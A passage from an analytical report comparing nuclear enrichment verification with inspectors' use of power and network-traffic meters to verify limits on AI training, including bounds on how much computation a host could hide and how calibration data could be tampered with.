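Coarse traffic readings avoid this problem. In a trial on two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin could distinguish training from text inference using only five-minute traffic averages, which don't show the timing of individual steps. For inspectors who want to rule out large training runs without learning much else, coarse traffic readings are therefore better than fine power readings, provided the inspectors can find every network link.

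### Uranium and computing as things to measure

Nuclear agreements limit enrichment itself, which OLEM reported directly. An AI agreement would limit training or operations rather than power use, so a power reading would be only indirect evidence of compliance.

The conversion from power to operations is also much less stable than that from gamma rays to uranium. A gram of uranium-235 emits the same number of gamma rays per second whatever the operator does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. The number format made the most difference, followed by the data, and the host controls both. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers.

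A host could use this freedom to hide work. It would run the declared job as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saved on something else. The most it could hide is

hidden operations = (D × (h − l) + U) / c,

where D is the number of declared operations, h and l are the highest and lowest plausible energy for each of them, U is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses when idle, and c is the lowest energy for a hidden operation.

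An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations in one second. If the host declares 42% of that, or 131 trillion, and each could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, their total energy use is uncertain by 143 joules. Uncertainty about idle power adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules each, about 361 trillion hidden operations could run on those 184 joules, or 1.16 times what the chip can do in 16-bit arithmetic. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work in 8-bit numbers runs twice as fast. This is a worst case that may not be achievable in practice. In real tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the energy total.

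Uranium-235 is also conserved at the blending point, so inspectors can check the readings on the three pipes against one another. Computing has no such balance. Inspectors can check the power meter against the cooling system, but neither shows how many operations the chips performed. The Americans could also weigh the cylinders of LEU on delivery, but AI training has no equivalent check because it produces a file that the host can copy or keep.

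The same chips can train a model or serve one, and they can switch between the two in seconds. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more dual-use than fissile material. An enrichment plant is also dual-use, but making weapons-grade uranium there requires new piping or another pass through the machines, and the gas that comes out is measurably different.

Computing has one advantage over enrichment, which is that the difference a meter must detect is much larger. Gas at 90% contains about 22 times as much uranium-235 as gas at 4%, while the training traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trial was at least 200,000 times as heavy as the text inference traffic. A crude meter can detect a difference that large, but only until the host finds a way to train with less communication.

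### Whether several meters can check one another

Inspectors could supplement a power meter with other checks. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the metered total with workloads that the host declares and inspectors rerun in part. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much such checks could narrow the energy bound, again for the A100.

| What inspectors know besides the energy total | Most computing a host could hide, as a share of capacity |
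|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy it took, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The last figure, 0.059, is close to the one from the balance at Seversk, where errors in the flow readings could have hidden at most 7% of the HEU flow. But the Seversk errors came from a working plant, while 0.059 depends on several things that inspectors can't yet establish. The most important is the clock speed of the host's chips, for which no trustworthy measurement exists. Without it, repeating the work barely lowers the bound, which stays at about 1. The calculation also assumes that inspectors' chips use almost the same energy per operation as the host's. If the difference were larger, as it might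 be between chips from different manufacturers, 0.34 would rise to 0.54.

Inspectors can't safely assume that any hidden training would use 16-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have already trained a large model with 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit assumption would let inspectors lower the 0.34 figure to 0.23.

Declarations are more helpful for detecting the wrong kind of work than for counting operations. Kimpson's alarm worked so well because it compared the chip's readings with recordings of declared work. But those recordings come from the host's own chips, so the host can try to corrupt them. Kimpson found that a minute and a half of training, mixed into about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level, was enough to make the alarm miss training that ran alongside inference at full speed. The tampering caused no extra false alarms, so inspectors would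 have had no sign of it. Testing the alarm with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem either, because the alarm still caught ordinary training.

OLEM has the same weakness if inspectors calibrate it with the enrichment that the operator declares, but they can take an independent sample of the gas instead. For AI chips, they would have to watch the host make the recordings, make sure that it ran nothing else, and then test the alarm with training that closely resembles the permitted work. Kimpson compares this to a problem in warhead verification, where inspectors need proof that the warhead they use as a template is genuine. Even then, an alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared. Inspectors would have to investigate whether it was a violation, as the IAEA does with an anomaly.

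Combining power and traffic readings is more promising, because some disguises work against only one of them. A battery, for example, can flatten a site's power draw but doesn't change the traffic between chips. Other changes could weaken both signals. If groups of chips exchanged gradients only rarely, traffic would fall, and the rhythm in the site's power would probably weaken too because the groups would no longer have to stay synchronized. Inspectors might then need a power meter on each group, which would reveal more about how the host divides its work.

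Combining meters with declarations could restore some of the cross-checking possible with uranium, but it would put the host's secrets at greater risk, because the strongest check is to rerun the declared work with the host's own code, data and weights.
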